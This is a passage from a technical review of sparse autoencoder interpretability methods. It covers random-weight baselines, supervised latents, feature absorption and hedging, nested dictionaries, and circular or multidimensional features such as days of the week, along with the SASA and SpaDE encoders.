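| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures how well changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts alone. The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe its latents, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. This second score is a weak test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs fitted to language models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs fitted to trained models.

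With three training runs per version, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30, so the claim that the baselines match them is too strong. In the soft-frozen baseline, each latent can still learn a large part of a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The fully random halves are the better baselines, and they did clearly worse on some measures, although their probing scores remained surprisingly high.

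No one seems to have directly rebutted the test yet. Korznikov and colleagues address the objection that latents may represent concepts in groups rather than one by one, as one would expect from feature splitting. With probes on five latents, the fully trained SAEs led the best baseline by 3 to 8%. They consider this a small advantage. But guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and measured from there, the lead in the Gemma example (0.849 against 0.797) is about 15%. This is some evidence that training makes groups of latents more informative.

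In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, and advises against using two of its metrics. The others were noisier and less able to distinguish between SAEs than expected. Similar scores may therefore reflect poor metrics more than similar dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. But they infer from the frozen versions' good scores that Top-K's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real activations. The scores can't establish this if they don't show whether an SAE's features are correct.

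In a related result, SAEs did worse than simple baselines on the steering benchmark AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can do better, but better steering wouldn't show that the latents are the network's own features.

### Three uses of labels

A researcher who wants to find the units behind "positive" already knows her concept, so she can label some reviews and train a probe. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods like this whenever the concept is known in advance. A probe needs examples with and without the concept, and preferably labels for whatever tends to accompany it, so that she can balance the data. However, a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. To describe or steer the model, she should still use the difference of class means.

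Supervised latents are part of an SAE's dictionary, reserved for labelled concepts. Yang and colleagues first trained an SAE with 10,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones, one per relation, on reconstruction and sparsity alone. They then added three terms to the training objective. The first rewards the SAE when the reserved latent for the question's relation is more active than the other five. The second penalises correlations between reserved and ordinary latents, and the third rewards reserved latents that suffice to predict the answer. This method requires a relation label and a correct answer for every training question.

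In layer 6, the right reserved latent was the most active of the six on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. Yang and colleagues then tried to make the model answer a different question, for example by adding the decoder direction for "university" when the question was about a birth date. The model answered the substituted question correctly in 85% of cases at a strength of 2, but in only 23% at a strength of 10, where most of its errors named the wrong entity of the right kind.

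Removing parts of the objective showed that good detection was neither sufficient nor necessary for control. Without the penalty on correlations, the reserved latents still identified the relation in 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording, but only 5% of the substitutions worked. Without the term for predicting answers, they identified it in only 17% of these questions, which is chance for six relations, yet 72% of the substitutions worked at a strength of 100.

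On questions that combine two relations, supervised latents also allowed more successful substitutions than a linear probe that was nearly 100% accurate. But Yang and colleagues steered with the probe's weights, and steering with the difference of class means would have been a fairer comparison.

The main drawback of supervised latents is that they no longer show how the model itself divides its concepts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective produces the match between relations and latents, so the match doesn't necessarily reflect the model's own structure. They also calculate the supervised version's effective number, about 1, from only the six reserved latents, so it couldn't have exceeded 6 and leaves out what the ordinary latents encode. The main experiments use GPT-2 and invented facts, with a list of relations fixed in advance.

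A researcher can also leave the SAE unchanged and look for a group of latents that together match a concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for image models with a method based on matching pursuit, which builds up a signal from one component at a time:

1. Record which images have the attribute and which latents are active on each image.
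2. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute, counting false alarms more heavily than misses.
3. Set aside the images with the attribute that this latent covers, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the match of the group, which counts as active if any of its members is.

Suppose only images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, latent B on 3, 4 and 5, and latent C on 1, 2 and 6. The method chooses A and then B, which raises the group's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.89. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect match scores 1. C alone matches the attribute as well as B does, but adding it to A would only add a false alarm on image 6. Choosing latents by their individual scores could therefore give A and C instead of A and B.

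This method needs a yes-or-no label for every attribute on every image. It ignores how strongly latents activate, so it can't use a latent that represents different concepts at different strengths. A larger dictionary also produces more matches by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

Klotz and colleagues add a test with pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. The group for "striped" should switch on and the group for "plain" should switch off. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so they recommend moderate sizes. Of the metrics they evaluated, only their two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This is encouraging, but an untrained SAE is easier to distinguish from a trained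 one than an SAE in which half of the weights have been trained.

The paired images test whether a change in the input reaches the right latents, but not whether changing those latents would change the right thing in the output. If the effects of latents add up, as they did for Mueller and colleagues, the side effects of the latents in a group add up too. Someone steering with a group would then have to choose how strongly to change each latent so that the side effects cancel, which requires labels for the unwanted concepts as well as the wanted one.

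## First-letter features that fail to fire

When an SAE splits a concept, people can often still name the pieces, such as biology and physics. It is harder to notice when a latent for the general concept responds to most of its cases but stays at zero on others, where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Chanin and colleagues, who named this failure absorption in 2024, found it while studying how language models spell, a convenient subject because the right answer is known for every word.

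In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B was given a few words with their first letters and then had to supply the first letter of a new word. In layer 3, an SAE with about 16,000 latents, 59 of them active on average, had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", activated instead.

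Ablating the "short" latent reduced the difference between the correct letter's score and the average score for all other letters by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When the probe's direction was first removed from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect, so it supplies the letter through its "starts with S" component. This component is small, with a cosine similarity to the probe of 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent's activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent does on other words.

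### Why training favours the gap

Let the perpendicular unit vectors g and s be the directions of the general feature, "starts with S", and the specific feature, "short". The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation vector is g for most S-words and g + s for "short". As with science and biology, rebuilding g + s takes a total activation of 2 with two latents, one along g and one along s, but only 1.41 with a single latent along g + s. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the single latent.

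The SAE's general latent must still fire on the other S-words but not on "short". Encoder weights of g − s achieve this, because their dot product is 1 with g and 0 with g + s.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the specific latent has taken over a fraction δ of the general direction, so that it points along s + δg. It then needs an activation of √(1 + δ²), the general latent supplies the remaining 1 − δ, and the sum is

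1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, and there the sum falls from 2 to 1.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to features of unequal strength. If the general feature is r times as strong as the specific one, the sparsity penalty is 1 + r with two latents and √(1 + r²) with one. This helps explain why absorption can occur at a cosine as low as 0.12. If the probe's direction is close to the general feature's, r is also about 0.12, and absorption reduces the penalty by 0.114, or 94% of the penalty for activating the general latent.

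Experiments with artificial features confirm the role of the hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one), absorption appeared. It weakened but persisted when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. The general latent's activation was then 1.00 without the specific feature and 0.67 with it. BatchTopK SAEs also showed absorption, although they have no penalty on the sum of activations, because representing "short" with one latent leaves room for another feature.

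### What happens to the attribution

Suppose the output is the component of the activation vector along g. Gradient times activation then gives each latent an attribution equal to its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with g. The general latent's attribution is 1 on most S-words but 0 on "short", where the "short" latent's attribution is 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1.

The total is right in both cases, and so is the score of the "short" latent, because removing that latent would remove the letter. The mistakes come from the latents' names. A researcher who sees a score of 0 for "starts with S" may conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter here and instead answers from some memory of the word "short". Ablating the "starts with S" latent would seem to confirm this, since the latent is already zero and ablating it changes nothing.

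Unlike in smearing, a single latent has the whole score on each input, but which latent it is varies between inputs. Averaging shares over inputs can hide this difference from smearing. If the general latent handles 80% of S-words and twenty word-specific latents handle 1% each, the average shares give an effective number of 3.0, although the effective number for each word is 1.

The researcher looking for positivity could run into the same problem. If every review that contains "masterpiece" is positive, a latent for that word may absorb the positive direction, and her positivity latent would not fire on some of the most enthusiastic reviews. She wouldn't discover this by reading the texts that activate the positivity latent most strongly, because those reviews aren't among them.

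Absorption may also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, the average effect was often as intended, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Detecting absorption

To find absorption systematically, one needs a reference that says where the general latent should have been active. Chanin and colleagues use a probe for this purpose:

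1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors of 80% of the words, and use the remaining words for the test.
2. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probes. Start with one latent and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random sample.
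4. For each of these words, use integrated gradients to estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the score for the correct letter relative to the others.
5. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
6. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The result is the absorption rate.

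They applied the test to layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, using Google DeepMind's published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs, including some Top-K SAEs, on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. The rate was higher in larger SAEs and in sparser ones, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear trend across layers.

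Adjusting the sparsity didn't solve the problem, as no SAE had latents that matched the probe. First-letter latents in very sparse SAEs gave few false alarms but missed many words, and those in less sparse SAEs did the opposite. The best compromise was 25 to 50 active latents in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers, but rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

The test probably underestimates absorption. It leaves out words on which the main latent is only weakly active, and words for which several specific latents share the general direction. It also stops working around layer 18. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it answers, so ablating latents at the word's position has little effect.

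Chanin and colleagues suggest a variant for later layers that replaces ablation with a latent's share of the probe's signal,

(f d · p) / (a · p),

where f is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction, a the activation vector and p the probe's weight vector. This share is cheap to compute in any layer, but it shows only that the latent carries the letter, not that the model uses it.

First letters are also an extreme case, because a word always determines its first letter. The experiment with 5% exceptions suggests that looser concepts such as sentiment can be partially absorbed, but the rates for letters are weak evidence of how common this is. Chanin and colleagues are most worried about latents for bias or deception, where even a few unexplained failures to fire could matter.

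### Dictionaries that are too small

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but can create another problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a dictionary without room for two correlated features mixes part of one into the latent for the other. They call this feature hedging.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and the general feature g occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with s in 10%, while neither occurs in the rest. A latent exactly along g misses s whenever it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards s lowers the error to 0.07. If g occurs alone in only 10% of inputs and together with s in 30%, the best tilt is 40 degrees. Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones, so reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing g perfectly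 and ignoring s.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here. Because s never occurs without g, adding some of s to the latent doesn't activate the latent on any additional inputs. When the two features were only positively correlated and s could occur alone, a strong enough penalty removed the mixture. When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of s, and the penalty again made no difference.

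Hedging produces false positives in attribution. Suppose the output is the amount of s, and the input contains only g, so the output is 0. With the 17-degree tilt, the latent's activation is 0.96 and its decoder direction has a component of 0.29 along s, so its score is 0.28 even though s is absent. Ablation doesn't expose the error, because removing the latent's contribution also removes its component along s, which lowers the output by the same 0.28.

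To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained two copies of an SAE further, adding 64 latents to one. If the old latents contain parts of features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should shift as they lose those parts. The hedging degree is the average size of this shift along the new latents' directions, minus its size along random directions. They use decoder directions because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction, while hedging changes both.

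In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer, and it never reached zero. But the small values in large SAEs are weak evidence of hedging. Trained directions concentrate where the activation vectors vary most, and ordinary fluctuations in training probably do too, so the shift along trained directions could exceed the shift along random ones without any hedging. The measure also counts shifts both towards and away from the new latents.

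In one example, adding a latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents produced one that responds to style sheets in web pages. The original latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, discourage absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. The training objective sums the reconstruction errors of the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary, so the early latents must reconstruct the activation vector without the later ones. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", its squared error on "short" is 2 when the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 when it is active.

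Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nested SAEs have substantially less absorption and splitting than other types on SAEBench. But the inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are small, so *Feature Hedging* describes nesting as trading absorption for hedging.

Absorption adds a negative component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one. Chanin and colleagues try to make the two cancel by giving each dictionary's error a weight β. They tested this with an inner dictionary of one latent, a general feature that occurs in 25% of inputs, and three specific features that each occur in 15% of the inputs containing the general feature. The SAE showed absorption when the inner dictionary's β was 0 and hedging when it was very large. With β = 0.25, it recovered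 all four features almost perfectly.

For Gemma-2-2B they used five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each dictionary's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. A multiple of 0 gives an ordinary SAE and a multiple of 1 gives the standard nested version. Over ten training runs for each value, a multiple of about 0.75 did better than 0 or 1 on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of how selectively latents affect a concept, and it still did well on absorption. It gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32. They couldn't explain why a second test of selective removal favoured higher multiples, since the two tests should measure the same thing. One weight also can't always balance both failures for every feature, so the method reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

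Martin-Linares and Ling instead use attribution to decide which latents to keep. Their method repeats a cycle of training and selection:

1. Train a nested SAE.
2. Score every latent in the smallest dictionary by the absolute value of gradient times activation, with the model's error at predicting the next token as the output. A latent's overall score is its 99th percentile over tokens.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
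4. Start a new SAE with the core's encoder weights, which stay fixed, and random values for everything else. Include the core in every nested dictionary.

They ran seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. The cores of the last two cycles had 197 latents in common. New SAEs built around these latents did better than standard nested SAEs on several benchmarks, notably absorption and editing single facts. At the sparsest settings, however, automatically generated descriptions of the latents became much less accurate. As a control, they trained an SAE with 197 random core latents, which almost stopped firing during training, while the selected core stayed in use.

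The gain in absorption is hard to credit to the attribution scores alone. In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents, so they are under less pressure to stay inactive when a specific latent is active, which could itself reduce absorption. A version that did count them showed similar overall trends, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. The selection step also can't detect gaps, because a latent that scores highly on 1% of tokens keeps its high 99th percentile however many other cases it misses. The next cycle then inherits its encoder weights, including any gap they contain. The noise in SAEBench is another reason for caution. The method also needs several full training runs to find the core.

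### Telling splitting from absorption

Splitting and absorption both leave a researcher with several latents where she expected one. The k-sparse probes in the detection test can help tell them apart. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Using both raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. A split raises the score noticeably because each of its latents covers many words, while a latent that absorbs the letter for a single word adds almost nothing. The threshold of 0.03 lies between these two gains, but a latent for a very common word could add more than that, and each latent in a split into many small pieces could add less.

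Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs trained on the same layer. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation and calculate how to reassign the energy of one SAE's latents to the other's with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for moving energy between two latents is low if they tend to be active on the same inputs and highest if they never are.

Suppose one S-word in ten is "short", and g and s are equally strong. The first SAE has separate latents for the letter and the word, and in the second, the "short" latent has absorbed the letter. Per S-word, the cheapest plan is:

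| From the first SAE | To the S latent | To the "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| S latent (energy 1.0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "short" latent (energy 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 |

The first row gives the absorbed fraction, 10%. Splitting the S latent into lowercase and capital letters could produce the same row, but the last column would differ. In their model of splitting, each piece receives energy only from the original latent and keeps that latent's direction. The absorbing latent receives half its energy from a latent for something else, and its direction is 45 degrees from g. By this standard, the biology and physics latents described earlier are a case of complete absorption, because each combines the direction for science with a more specific one.

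In a real SAE, this sign could be very faint. The general feature's share of the absorbing latent's energy equals the squared cosine between their directions, which is about 0.12² = 1.4% for the "short" latent in Gemma. The comparison also requires another SAE that represents both features separately, and sparsity penalties make such an SAE harder to find.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove their result only for an isolated pair of features, but in a complete dictionary all latents compete for the same energy. Their main experiments compare SAEs from different training runs and don't test the method on known cases of absorption. The result also depends on measuring similarity by activations. If the researcher instead measures it by effects on the output, and the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions, the optimal plan can pair the latents differently, in which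 case its first row no longer gives the absorbed fraction.

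## Concepts that need more than one dimension

In the cases so far, each concept had a single direction that the coordinates didn't match. Some concepts have no single direction. The standard example is the day of the week. The days form a cycle, and several language models place them in order around a circle, which spans two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

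A single direction captures only part of a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A direction that points at Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, 0.62, so it doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. A slightly rotated direction gives them different values, but any direction in the plane accounts for exactly half of the variance.

Two separate features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for a feature that is really two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be roughly independent, and a word usually names only one breed of dog, so location and dog breed would both be reducible. A circle is not reducible, because its coordinates depend on each other however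 the axes are turned. For example, if the first coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8.

### Covering a circle with single latents

If only one latent can be active at a time, it can exactly reproduce only points along its direction. For a point on the unit circle at an angle φ from that direction, the smallest error is sin φ. With n evenly spaced directions, every point is within an angle of π/n of the nearest one, so the worst error is sin(π/n). Keeping this error to at most 0.1 requires at least 32 directions, because 31 give 0.101 and 32 give 0.098.

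Two perpendicular directions can reproduce every point in a plane exactly if both can be active at once and their coefficients can be negative. An SAE's latents can't be negative, but three directions 120 degrees apart can also reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at a time.

With 32 latents, the attribution for one text falls on a single latent, which depends on the text's position on the circle. Over many texts that cover the circle evenly, the scores can spread over all 32 latents, so a list of top latents suggests 32 concepts when there is only one. Removing one latent affects only the texts on its part of the circle, which seems to confirm that the concepts are separate.

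The network may nevertheless use the plane as a whole. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then edited the activation vector at the day's name, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and setting the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation vector from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months correctly, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

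### Seven points or a ring

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the arcs between the days have meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. If the arcs had no meaning, one latent per day would be a better description.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length outside the plane, along the measured difference between late and early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

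Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce vectors along the arcs between days either. The vectors moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days. Small steps around the circle in an early layer had little effect near a day and a large effect between days, as one would expect from seven separate states.

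These results make seven latents a reasonable way to list the days. But a list of seven unrelated latents would still leave out the order of the days and the plane they share, which Engels and colleagues manipulated to change the answers. Days of the week are also a poor test of curved concepts in general, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for future work.

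### Why training favours many directions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why an SAE may use many latents for such a concept. One is a generalisation of the circle count. Suppose a feature takes values at distance t from the origin that fill at least a patch of a sphere in d dimensions, and the SAE may use at most k latents at a time for it. If k is smaller than d, an error of at most ε requires at least

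C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. (They let a direction also stand for its opposite, so 16 are enough for the circle.) With one active latent and an error of 10%, the power of ten in this formula rises by one with each added dimension, so the number of directions grows exponentially. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough and the error is zero.

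This argument rarely applies to a circle, because an SAE with a hundred active latents has enough to use two or three for the day of the week. It matters more for features with many dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activation vectors, each the sum of four features with 1 to 16 dimensions. A Top-K SAE with 64 active latents used about two latents per dimension, or 32 for each of the largest features. With only 32 active latents, the SAE used 647 latents for each of the largest features but still used 8 for four-dimensional features. It explained only 47% of the largest features' variance, down from 93%, so some of the 647 latents may result from poor reconstruction rather than a fine division of the feature.

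The other reason is the penalty on the sum of activations, which also encourages splitting and absorption. Reconstructing the point (0.71, 0.71) on the unit circle takes a total activation of 1.41 with two latents that point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1 with a single latent that points directly at it.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with a moderate sparsity penalty, adding any direction in the plane to the dictionary lowers the average loss over the circle, unless that direction repeats or reverses one of the two axes. The same holds for spheres in more dimensions. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input, which a trained encoder only approximates. It doesn't cover Top-K SAEs, which have no such penalty, or show which dictionary an SAE learns in training.

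SAEs trained on real activations use more latents than these concepts have dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and reconstructed concepts such as days, colours and temperatures from a growing number of latents, as reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions.) On average over concepts and SAE types, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that each concept occupies. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these latents would not learn that it is part of a representation of time.

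### Groups of directions that switch on together

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), makes groups of directions compete instead of single directions:

1. Divide the dictionary into groups of r directions each.
2. For each group, compute r numbers from the activation vector, p_k = E_k a. These may be negative.
3. Keep the s groups with the longest vectors p_k and set all others to zero.
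4. Add up the contributions D_k p_k of the remaining groups to rebuild the activation vector.

Training minimises the squared error plus a multiple of Σ‖D_k E_k‖∗. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions, so each dimension a group uses adds to the penalty. Using several coordinates at once within an active group adds no further penalty, so training doesn't favour adding directions between the axes. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts it in one group, provided that r is at least d and the penalty isn't too strong. They haven't proved that the encoder selects the right groups when several features are present.

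The sum of gradient-times-activation scores within a group doesn't depend on the choice of axes inside the group, just as the sum over a whole layer doesn't depend on the layer's basis.

SASA was compared with three types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active numbers per token, which for SASA meant 20 groups of 6. The prediction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation vector. It is 0% for a vector of zeros and 100% for the original. Family absorption applies the first-letter test to ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

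| | Top-K | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Family absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA halved absorption, but its reconstruction was slightly worse and descriptions of its units predicted their activity slightly less well. The improvement on first letters also depends on the settings. With 60 active numbers, first-letter absorption was 9.1% for BatchTopK and 10.7% for SASA. Matryoshka SAEs had the most first-letter absorption here but have less than other types on SAEBench, which is another reason to be careful with such comparisons. The family test also favours SASA, because it compares a group of six directions with a single latent.

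Another test used up to six SAE latents, or one SASA group, to predict which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which day of the week. SASA was right 86.2% of the time, against 68.9% for the best SAE. However, the test only used latents and groups that were active on at least half of the family's examples. This excludes a latent that is active only for Monday, though such latents would be among the best at telling the days apart. The result therefore shows that one SASA group can encode both the family and the member, but not that an ordinary SAE fails to encode the member.

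The steering results are clearer. In Mistral 7B, removing the activity in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing other groups or random directions left it at about 85% or more. Adding the group's steering vector at double strength raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, whereas control vectors never raised it above 8.3%. These figures cover month names as a whole, so they don't show whether the group controls which month the model names.

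### Larger dictionaries

Researchers often hope that a larger dictionary will reveal rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether the additional latents could instead go to common concepts that are already in the dictionary. They treat training as the problem of dividing N latents among features so as to minimise

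Σ p_i L(n_i),

where p_i is the frequency of feature i and L(n_i) is the loss on it with n_i latents. They assume that frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss falls as n^−β.

Latents are divided best among features when adding one to any feature would reduce the loss by the same amount. This makes n_i proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, about a third of all latents would go to the most common feature, and a dictionary ten times as large would find five times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where only the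 most common feature was curved and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Whether this runaway growth happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the origin, the loss for some of the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. Varying distance seems more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the strength of the day, month and year features in GPT-2 varies. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against runaway growth.

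They also tried to estimate α from published SAEs for Gemma 2. Latent frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74, which they take to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the power is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. Neither reading is reliable, because latent frequencies need not match feature frequencies.

Comparing decoder directions is another way to check whether SAEs divide curved features finely. If they do, many latents should have close neighbours, since adjacent directions among 32 evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In one Gemma layer, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 in some SAEs, and in the SAE they examined closely, the neighbour in each pair never fired. They found more close neighbours in an SAE for Inception, an image classifier,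 but these may just be duplicates. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in two published SAEs and found a median of 1.67 latents per dimension in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2. These results point to moderate redundancy rather than dictionaries that use most of their latents for a few curved concepts, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

### The shapes that encoders assume

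The explanation so far has been the training objective, but the encoder also limits which regions of activation space a latent can respond to. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these regions for common types of SAE. A ReLU latent is active wherever w·a + b is positive, which is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a variant with a minimum activation, also responds to a half-space. On a circle, such a boundary cuts off an arc, so latents for single days are easy to learn. But no half-space can isolate a concept whose activation vectors are surrounded by those of other concepts.

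A Top-K latent is active when its value is among the k largest. Without bias terms, this depends only on the direction of the activation vector, so the latent is active in wedges that start at the origin. Top-K also allows the same number of latents for every input, as if all concepts had the same dimension.

To avoid both assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each of its latents has a prototype, a point W_i in activation space, and its activation is

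z_i = max(0, τ − λ|a − W_i|²),

where λ sets how quickly activation falls with distance and τ is the number that makes all the activations sum to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 from three prototypes, τ is 0.8 and the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second squared distance grows to 1.5, only the first latent remains active. The number of active latents therefore adapts to the input, and each latent responds to a limited region around its prototype.

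One test used clusters of points in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. The best SpaDE latent reached 1 for both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, Top-K explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other types adapted better to each cluster's dimension, and with the right settings the number of active SpaDE latents almost matched it.

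SpaDE also did well on trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. In DINOv2, a successor to DINO, it had the best single latents overall for images of ten classes, and a few classes had a latent that matched them perfectly.

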